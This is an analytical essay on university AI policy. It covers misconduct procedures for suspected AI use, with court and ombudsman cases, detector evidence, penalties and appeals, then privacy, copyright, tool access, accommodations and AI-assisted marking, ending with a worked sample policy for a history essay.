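A misconduct case can harm a student even if it is dismissed. Futurism's *Witch Hunt* recounts how Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for a result while she applied for graduate jobs with a transcript that read "results withheld". She told ABC that it was then hard to enter nursing because most employers wanted a graduate year. Withholding results in effect penalises students before a decision is made, so a policy should set a deadline for inquiries and let students show employers their other marks in the meantime.

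Universities that use detectors also need a rule on what a score can prove. Turnitin itself warned against using its score as the sole basis for action against a student. Under Yeshiva University's rules, a score may prompt a conversation but can't support a finding on its own. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, is less strict. Its *Casework note* tells decision-makers to understand a detector's limits, weigh its result against other evidence and give the student the report. Queen's advises staff against using detectors at all.

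Yeshiva's rule is a reasonable compromise, but the word "alone" leaves a gap. An instructor who sees a score of 98% and then rereads the essay will probably think it sounds like AI. That impression isn't independent evidence, because the score prompted it. The rule would be stronger if it required evidence that would count against the student even without the score, such as an invented source.

### The first conversation

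An informal conversation can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, but the facts in a New York court ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), suggest that it can also create one. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it zero, met Newby three days later and filed a misconduct report the same day.

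The professor reported that Newby denied using AI to write the essay but said he had used Grammarly. According to Newby's court petition, he denied using Grammarly to write it. Both accounts could be true if he used Grammarly only for corrections. A better question would have been which Grammarly features he used, and on which sentences.

Staff can also misreport a student's answer. In one complaint from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university said that an international student had admitted in a viva (an oral examination) to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The OIA told the university to reconsider, although it accepted a separate finding that another person had given the student too much help.

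Mistakes in these cases matter more as universities rely more on what students say. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of the misconduct procedures at all 140 UK universities, found that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. All three can be good evidence, but a frightened student may agree to a vague accusation to end the meeting. Before the meeting, the instructor should tell the student in writing which passage raised the question. Afterwards, the student should get a note of what was said and a chance to correct it, and the mark shouldn't change until then.

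Students also need to know whether admitting to AI use will reduce the penalty. In another OIA complaint, a student had admitted in a viva to using AI for a dissertation but hadn't declared it on the form. The university gave a mark of zero, and the student objected to getting no credit for honesty. The OIA found the penalty proportionate, partly because the student had been through an earlier misconduct process that explained the rules.

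Yale, by contrast, suspended Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student, for a year for "not being forthcoming" with the committee investigating AI use in an exam, Yale Daily News reported. The committee decided only later that Rignol had broken the exam rules, for which it gave him a failing grade. An innocent student who keeps denying a charge can look evasive, so a policy should punish a lack of candour only when the university can show that a specific statement was false. It should also say how far an early admission reduces the penalty.

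### Gathering evidence

Under the OIA's guidance, the university has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to make the case, so students don't have to disprove an accusation. The OIA still encourages staff to ask for notes and drafts because this gives students a chance to explain how they worked. Asking for them shifts the burden to students only if staff treat missing notes as proof.

ACU's integrity officers went much further, asking students for handwritten and typed notes and their complete internet search histories, according to emails that Dataconomy describes. A search history can't show that a student didn't use AI, since the student might have used another device, and it may reveal medical or religious matters unrelated to the essay. A policy should rule out requests for complete search histories and let students choose which records to offer.

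Universities must share their own evidence too. One OIA complaint came from an autistic student whose university had compared an essay with the student's earlier work without revealing all of the comparisons. The panel also failed to deal properly with the student's planning notes. When the university reconsidered the case on the OIA's recommendation, it found no misconduct.

In a third successful complaint, the university had relied on a viva alone. The student said that the long gap since submission had affected their recall, and that they had used Grammarly believing it was allowed. The OIA objected that the university had shared no evidence beforehand and had asked about the subject but not about how the student did the work. A viva should take place within a few weeks of submission, with the essay available to consult.

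References are among the easiest evidence to check, as a Dutch judge showed in the summer of 2026. A marketing student at the University of Groningen submitted a thesis with AI-generated errors in its reference list. He admitted this at once, explained that ChatGPT had introduced the errors when it reorganised the list, and produced an earlier version without them. The examination board still found fraud, because three sources cited in the text were missing from the list and the board assumed AI had invented them too. The judge searched for all three and found them. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Council of State, the country's highest education court, cleared him but not two other students that summer. The court wants solid evidence for findings of AI fraud.

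Nonexistent sources can sustain a case even when the detector evidence is doubtful. On 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a master's student's dismissal over a thesis on international dispute resolution law, according to Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. The student argued that detectors were unreliable, but the court said this didn't invalidate the other evidence, which included an expert's finding that the thesis cited court rulings that didn't exist. Invented rulings are serious in a law thesis, whether a person or AI wrote it, but they don't by themselves show that AI wrote the rest.

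### Deciding the case

The standard of proof is how convincing the case has to be. The OIA's guidance uses the balance of probability, which requires a breach to be more likely than not. Adelphi's code of conduct and the University of Minnesota's hearing panel used much the same test. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the panel has to clear the student. Yeshiva's AI policy applies the university's "existing standard of proof" without stating what it is.

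"More likely than not" is a low standard of proof. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, about 69% of the students flagged at a 4% error rate were guilty, so a flag alone would meet the standard. But a panel that accepted flags as proof would also find against 36 innocent students. This is the best argument for a rule against deciding cases by detector scores. It is also a reason to require stronger evidence before suspending or expelling anyone, even though some students who cheated would then escape those penalties.

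A misconduct finding can be unsound even if it doesn't rely on an AI detector. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but no AI. Four graders suspected AI use, and one compared Yang's answers with a chatbot's. After a full hearing, a panel unanimously expelled Yang without relying on detector evidence. It credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

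Laura Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. A panel can examine the irrelevant sources and inconsistent testimony. The graders' ability to recognise AI writing is much weaker evidence, because experienced graders have done badly when researchers tested them.

Fairbairn and Sokol (2026), in *UK universities’ academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, surveyed 12 lawyers who work on academic misconduct cases. Nine thought panels had a poor grasp of the burden and standard of proof, and eleven said decision-makers lacked adequate training. But eight of the 12 had represented only students, and both researchers work for a firm that handles students' appeals. The OIA's cases are better evidence that some panels give inadequate reasons, though they can't show how many do.

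Marshall (2026), in *Now that’s what I call The Secret Life of Students 2026*, acknowledges that AI misconduct becomes harder to prove when universities follow fair procedures by sharing evidence and giving proper reasons. Some guilty students will get away with it. That is tolerable if a supervised task also protects the mark, but much harder to accept if the essay is the only assessment.

### When the student asked first

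Before deciding whether a student used AI, a panel should check whether the student had permission. Yeshiva offers a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise students who ask in good faith what is allowed and follow the answer. It applies in full to misconduct inquiries, so an instructor can't treat asking as a sign of guilt.

The protection covers a student who follows the instructor's written answer. A student who gets informal permission after class has nothing to show a panel. The policy can easily fix this by letting the student confirm the answer by email: "You said I could use AI to check my grammar, so I'll do that unless you tell me otherwise." The policy should also name who can give permission, since students may ask a teaching assistant instead of the instructor.

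Yeshiva's safe harbour doesn't cover a student who breaks a clear rule and admits it afterwards. That is sensible, but the university could still reduce the penalty.

### Keeping penalties in proportion

Universities classify small breaches differently. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China treats errors in attributing AI content as minor, especially where the course allows AI with clear attribution. The University of Kent's *Types of Academic Misconduct* puts using AI beyond the permitted scope in the same category as failing to acknowledge it. Yeshiva University treats all undisclosed AI use as misconduct. Placing breaches in the same category doesn't require the same penalty for each, but it makes that more likely if the panel has no further guidance.

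The three kinds of breach do different harm. If a student forgets to declare permitted feedback, the mark is as valid as it would have been with the form. If AI rephrased paragraphs against the rules, the mark is misleading about the student's prose but may still reflect their research. An essay written entirely by AI shows almost nothing about the student. A policy could use a scale like this:

| Breach | First time | Repeated |
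|---|---|---|
| Permitted use, not declared | Complete the declaration, with no change to the mark | Written warning |
| Use beyond the permitted level | Redo the affected part without AI, and receive a written warning | Zero for the assignment, with a capped resit |
| Work wholly generated by AI | Zero, with a supervised resit capped at a pass | Fail the course, or suspension |

Inventing sources is a separate offence and needs its own entry. A deliberate lie may justify raising the penalty by one step, but a blank form doesn't prove that the student lied deliberately.

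The OIA favours teaching over punishment for minor or first breaches, and asks panels to explain why a lighter penalty wouldn't be enough. This explanation is useful because a penalty can affect much more than one assignment. The student whose "admission" didn't appear in the transcript had to retake the module and was told to expect a 10% cut in the overall degree mark.

### The appeal

At Adelphi, the integrity officer who notified Newby of the violation also rejected his appeal. The court held that this made the right to appeal meaningless. It also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser and ignored results from two other detectors, which rated the essay as human-written. Those results were weak evidence too, but the university had to consider them. The professor had emailed Newby that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again.

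In January 2026 the court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, but it didn't decide who wrote the essay. American courts mostly ask whether a university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision, which helps explain why Newby won and Yang lost. Yang had months of notice, an advocate and a hearing with cross-examination. A federal court had already dismissed another of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025, partly because Yang hadn't yet used every remedy available in Minnesota, according to LCW's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case*.

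Courts are a poor substitute for a good internal appeal. Newby waited 14 months after the accusation, and the Dubai student waited nearly three years. Students who sue can also lose their privacy. A University of Michigan student who was given probation and a 1,000-word reflective essay argues that staff could mistake disability-related writing traits for signs of AI use. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to let her sue anonymously, without deciding whether the discipline was lawful.

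An internal appeal can be much simpler. According to Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown got an F overturned through one. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal and be able to consider new evidence as well as the procedure.

### Three cases from one course

Suppose the influenza course lets AI explain terms and point out problems in a draft, but not write or rephrase anything. Students must declare what they used.

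Ana asks ChatGPT to find weaknesses in her finished draft but leaves the declaration blank. Her instructor learns of the use when Ana mentions it while explaining a revision. The use was allowed, so Ana fills in the declaration and keeps her mark, and no panel needs to meet.

Ben, who grew up speaking Spanish, had a chatbot rephrase half of his paragraphs and declared it as "help with my English". When the instructor asked what that meant, he explained. Ben didn't hide what he did, but it is a breach because the course teaches students to argue in their own words. He should resubmit those paragraphs in his own words, with no cap on the mark, and get a written warning. If he had asked by email beforehand whether AI could help with his English and the instructor had replied "yes, that's fine", the safe harbour should protect him. The instructor may have meant only grammar, but Ben couldn't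 have known that.

Carla's essay cites two articles that don't exist, and its argument has nothing in common with the plan she submitted in week 6. A colleague has run it through a detector, which scored it 98%. The course bars detectors for individual essays, so the panel ignores the score. Carla says the references came from an AI search and that she changed her mind after reading more.

The missing articles prove that she cited sources she hadn't opened, but not that AI wrote the essay. The panel should send her the plan and the essay, then ask what changed her mind. If she can name a real source and explain how it led her to the new argument, the panel should penalise only the references. If she can't explain the change or say what her essay argues, the panel can reasonably find that AI probably wrote it, and give zero with a capped, supervised resit. Her lack of notes doesn't count against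 her. If the panel still can't decide whether AI wrote the essay, it has to clear her of that charge, but she still has to pass the supervised task to pass the course.

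## Privacy, access and accommodations, with a complete policy worked out

A policy with AI rules for every stage of an essay can easily omit what people may put into a chatbot, who pays for it, what disabled students may use, and what rules apply to staff.

### What people may enter into a chatbot

Suppose a tutor pastes a student's essay, with the name on it, into a free chatbot to get ideas for comments. In the United States, the main law on this is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which applies to universities that receive federal education funding. It bars them from releasing education records without the student's written consent, with some exceptions (Congressional Research Service, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, 2026). An education record is material directly related to a student that the university, or someone acting for it, maintains.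 A stored essay seems to fit that definition, but in 2002 the Supreme Court left open whether even the grades on individual assignments count once students have handed in the work.

One exception lets a university share records with an outside company that does work its own employees would otherwise do. The university must directly control how the company keeps and uses the records, for example through a contract, and the company may use them only for that work. A tool the university has licensed can meet these conditions, but a tutor's personal account probably doesn't. A university may also share records after removing everything that could identify the student. Deleting the name may not be enough if the essay describes the student's family or hometown.

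FERPA restricts universities, not students, so students can paste their own essays into an AI tool. Students can't sue under FERPA, because the Department of Education enforces it and can withhold funds. Clarke (2026) points out that the department last amended the rules significantly in 2011 and that they lack clear cybersecurity requirements. A university therefore needs to put its security requirements in its contract with the AI company.

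In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a university's use of AI involves personal data, and Britain has its own version. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are both personal data, even if the script carries only a number and the examiner doesn't know whose it is. The court added that candidates have a legitimate interest in being able to object to their answers being sent to third parties without permission. The case concerned an accountancy exam under an older law, but the reasoning seems to fit a university essay too. A European tutor who replaces the student's name with a candidate number is therefore probably still sharing personal data.

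A contract doesn't make every use acceptable. Brigham Young University's *ChatGPT Edu Data Guidelines* allow most confidential data in the university's licensed version of ChatGPT when there is a legitimate need, but require special approval for names or ID numbers.

Students can also expose other people's information. A history student might interview retired dockworkers and ask a chatbot to find themes in the transcripts. University of Salford's *Data protection when using Gen AI* cautions that public tools may keep such transcripts, and that switching off model training in ChatGPT's settings doesn't give the same protection as a university account. A policy could cover both students and staff like this:

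> Do not enter another student's work, or anything that identifies another person, into a chatbot. Staff may enter student work only into tools that the university has approved for that purpose.

An instructor whose assignment includes interviews would need to add an exception for students who use an approved tool and whose interviewees have agreed.

### Course materials and library articles

Universities disagree about whether students may upload slides and readings to AI tools. The University of Bath's *Student guidance on uploading documents to GenAI tools or third party websites* is among the strictest. It lets students upload only their own original work unless the copyright holder agrees, and it covers Copilot and Grammarly as well as ChatGPT. The University of Cumbria's ban on uploading course materials and full articles applies only to public or unapproved tools. The University of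 Technology Sydney's *Copyright and Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) allows uploading one scanned chapter or article to a private tool, meaning one that doesn't train a model on the material.

Bath tells students that uploading other people's research articles breaks the law. British copyright law may be less strict. Learning on Screen's *AI and copyright in education* says that pasting a whole article into an AI tool can infringe copyright, even just to get a summary. It also says that fair dealing, an exception for limited copying, may apply in some cases.

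Library licences are often a clearer obstacle. Klesch (2026), in an answer for Charles Darwin University's library in Australia, explains that most database licences explicitly prohibit uploading content to AI tools. The library offers a licensed AI research assistant instead.

Yeshiva requires students to get the instructor's permission before uploading course materials, including copyrighted readings, but an instructor usually can't give permission on behalf of a journal's publisher. Instructors can more easily permit uploads of the assignment sheet and marking criteria, and should do so explicitly so that students can use them when asking for feedback.

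### Paid and free tools

In the HEPI survey, 38% of students said their university provided generative AI tools, up from 23% in 2025 and 9% in 2024. Half thought their university should provide them. The 38% may be too high. When asked which tools were provided, students most often named ChatGPT, and Stephenson and Armstrong can't tell whether those students had a licensed version or were just allowed to use the free one.

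Students may not use the AI tools their university provides. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,000 students at British universities. Fewer than 20% paid for AI, at an average of £20 a month, and 60% mostly used their own free tools rather than any their university provided. Free versions are generally less capable and have lower usage limits, and private accounts protect data less well than institutional ones.

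Yeshiva promises at least one free or licensed tool wherever an assignment requires AI. An ordinary free chatbot would satisfy this promise, despite its weaker privacy. The promise also doesn't apply where AI is optional, so a student with a £20 subscription may get better feedback than a classmate without one. Stephenson and Armstrong's recommendation is better because it covers tools that are "necessary or advantageous" for a course.

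Some students don't want to use AI. In Gow and Illingworth's survey, 30% didn't use it, and more than half of students said ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them. Instructors who require AI should therefore consider offering an alternative task, unless using AI is itself a learning outcome.

### Assistive technology

Many programs that read text aloud or turn speech into text now use AI. If a policy bans AI without an exemption, a student who has dictated essays for years could violate it.

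Yeshiva has an exemption, but two sections of its policy conflict. The definitions exempt assistive technology under a documented accommodation only if it is part of, or integrated with, the word processor. A later section says that the policy doesn't limit such technology at all. A student with a separate dictation program is protected by one section and not by the other. Clearer wording would be:

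> You may use any assistive technology that the disability office has approved for you, including AI software outside your word processor. You do not have to declare it. If it would do something the assignment assesses, the office and the instructor will agree on an alternative with you before you start.

The second sentence matters because a declaration would reveal the student's disability to the marker. The third deals with cases such as a spelling test, where approved software might supply the answers. The exemption should also apply in supervised tasks.

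### AI in marking and feedback

The University of Melbourne and the University of Sydney both hold staff responsible for marks and feedback, but they differ on how much AI may contribute. The table compares Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* with Sydney's *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?*

| Staff use of AI | Melbourne | Sydney |
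|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a mark for work that counts | Apparently allowed if staff review it, but AI can't be the sole basis of the mark | Prohibited |
| Writing the first comments on work that counts | Allowed if staff review them | Prohibited, but AI may polish the marker's comments or suggest more |
| Marking practice work | Same rules as for work that counts | Allowed, with regular human review |
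| Students' choice | They can opt out | They must consent before staff submit their work to AI for feedback or practice marks |

Sydney's rule on marks is safer because a marker who sees a suggested 68 before reading the essay will probably stay close to it, even with full authority to change it. The suggestion may not be reliable enough to justify that influence, since three AI models marking the same oral exams in New York rarely agreed on a score.

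Sydney's rule on comments would stop staff from starting with AI suggestions on work that counts towards a grade. In the economics trial described earlier, students wrote better final drafts when teaching assistants could see such suggestions while commenting. A reasonable compromise is to allow the suggestions on drafts and have a person decide the final mark without seeing an AI-generated mark.

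The EU's AI Act may soon leave European universities with less choice. From 2 December 2027, its rules for high-risk systems will apply to AI that evaluates learning outcomes, according to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (2026). The Act exempts some narrow supporting tasks that don't materially influence a decision. Correcting the grammar of a marker's comments might qualify, but suggesting the mark probably wouldn't.

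Staff should also declare their AI use. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) argue that teachers can't ask students to cite AI-generated material if they don't do so themselves. Student members of Sydney's working group on AI called staff disclosure essential for trust. It also matters because students can't refuse to have AI assess their work if nobody tells them about it.

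### How often to review the policy

Yeshiva will review its policy at least once a year. The University of South Alabama's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage for Faculty and Student Use in Academic Coursework* (2026) was last reviewed in July 2026, and its next required review is in July 2030.

Four years is too long between policy reviews. A policy written in July 2022 would have predated ChatGPT, and by its review in 2026, agents could complete whole online courses. South Alabama can revise its policy sooner, but a busy committee may not meet until it has to.

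Even a yearly review can miss an important change. Internet Policy Review gives the hypothetical example of a tool approved for drafting feedback that starts proposing grades after an update, and argues that this change should require new academic approval. A policy could therefore combine a yearly review with an immediate one whenever a tool takes on a new role in assessment. The list of approved tools should be a separate document that staff can update at any time.

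Policy wording also lasts longer when the reasons it gives don't depend on how good the tools are. The American Historical Association gives two reasons against using an AI summary to criticise a historian's approach: AI often makes basic errors, and the student hasn't engaged with the scholarship. Only the first reason gets weaker as the tools improve.

### A policy for one history essay

In a 2024 survey of 148 members of the American Historical Association, 92.6% said they would appreciate guidance and sample language for their course policies. The association's table of acceptable uses is a good start, but it covers history courses in general. Queensland University of Technology's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Assessment* has a more specific example from an anatomy course, which goes through one assignment stage by stage. The task sheet already provides a structure, for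 instance, so the example doesn't recommend using AI to suggest one.

The policy below follows a similar layout and covers a 2,000-word essay in a second-year course on nineteenth-century cities. The course has 60 students, and the university provides a chatbot.

**AI policy for the city essay**

The essay and the supervised task assess whether you can:

- ask a historical question that the surviving sources can answer
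- interpret primary sources in context
- weigh historians' explanations and build your own argument

Spelling and grammar carry no marks.

| Clause | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic | AI may give you background. Write three possible questions in class in week 3 before asking AI about any of them. | Asking a good question is part of the mark. |
| 2. Sources | AI may suggest search terms and sources. Search the library catalogue too, open every source you cite, and give the page. | You can't judge a source you haven't opened. |
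| 3. Reading | AI may summarise articles to help you decide what to read. Read what you cite, and interpret primary sources yourself. | Interpretation is part of the mark. |
| 4. Planning | AI may comment on a plan you have written, but may not supply an argument or outline. | The argument has to be yours. |
| 5. Drafting | AI may list spelling and grammar errors for you to correct. It may not write, rephrase or translate any of the essay, even if you rewrite the result. | Choosing your words helps you work out what you think. |
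| 6. Feedback | Once you have a full draft, AI may point out problems and suggest what to check. It may not supply wording, claims or evidence. | You learn more by solving the problem yourself. |
| 7. Declaration | Everyone submits one: either "I did not use AI", or which tool you used, at which stages, and one suggestion you accepted or rejected and why. Leave out your word processor's spelling and grammar checker. Permitted use will not lower your mark. | Your marker should know what help you had. |
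| 8. Records | Keep your notes and drafts until marks are final. Gaps in them are not evidence of misconduct. | You can use them to show how you worked. |
| 9. Supervised task | In week 11 you will have 50 minutes with a printed copy of your essay and a new source. Explain two of your choices and how the source affects your argument. This is worth 60% of the assignment mark, and you must pass it to pass the course. If you fail, you can have a ten-minute conversation about your essay before the mark is final. | It shows what you can do without AI. |
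| 10. Tools and privacy | The university's chatbot is free and does everything allowed here. You may also use no AI. You may paste in this page, but not slides, library articles, other students' work or anything that identifies another person. | Nobody should have to pay, and other people have rights over their work and data. |
| 11. Assistive technology | You may use anything the disability office has approved for you, including in the supervised task, without declaring it. If it would do something we assess, we will agree on an alternative with you before you start. | The task should test your history, not your disability. |
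| 12. Staff | A person will read your essay, write the comments and decide the mark. Staff will not put your essay into AI. | You should know who is judging your work. |
| 13. Questions | Email the course leader, Dr Osei, who will reply within two working days. You will not be penalised for asking, or for following the written answer. If you get no reply before the deadline, don't use AI for that purpose. | Asking should be safer than guessing. |
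| 14. Changes | These rules will not become stricter during the term. We will review them before the course runs again. | You need to be able to plan, and the tools change quickly. |

### Four students

Maya asks the university's chatbot to explain what a poor rate was. Once she has a full draft, she asks it to find weaknesses, and it flags a paragraph that relies on a single newspaper. She finds a second newspaper in the library, rewrites the paragraph and declares what she did. Clauses 1, 6 and 7 cover all of this. In the supervised task, she can explain why she added the second source.

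Leila has dyslexia and dictates her essays. Her software can also smooth out sentences, but using that feature would break clause 5. Clause 11 requires an agreement before she starts, so she, the disability office and Dr Osei agree that she will dictate with the feature switched off. She uses the same software in a separate room for the supervised task. Her marker doesn't need to know about her dyslexia or these arrangements.

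Jonas has a chatbot turn his notes into paragraphs, rewrites every sentence and declares that he didn't use AI. Clause 5 clearly forbids this, but nobody notices. He is unlikely to be the only one, since more than 10% of the students in Gow and Illingworth's survey admitted using AI for all or most assessments even when told not to.

Suppose Jonas scores 50 on the supervised task and 72 on the essay, where he would have got 55 without AI. His overall mark is about 59 instead of 52. Marking the essay pass or fail, as suggested earlier, would prevent that, but better wording wouldn't.

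Tom finds 20 articles through the library and has time to read eight. Clause 3 allows AI to summarise articles, so he uploads all 20 to his own free chatbot, which breaks clause 10. If he had noticed clause 10, he might have given the chatbot only the titles, and it might then have based its summaries on little more than the abstracts. Clause 3 fails because it permits AI summaries without providing an acceptable way to get them. The American Historical Association's table has the same gap, since it allows AI summaries without specifying how the AI should get the article.

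Tom should get an explanation, not a misconduct charge, and the clause should read:

> 3. Reading. Use abstracts or the AI research assistant on the library's search page to decide what to read. You may upload an article to the university's chatbot only if the article's licence allows it. Read what you cite, and interpret primary sources yourself.

Clause 10 then needs the words "except as clause 3 allows" after "library articles". If the library has no licensed assistant, the instructor should leave it out of clause 3, and Tom can choose his eight articles from the abstracts.
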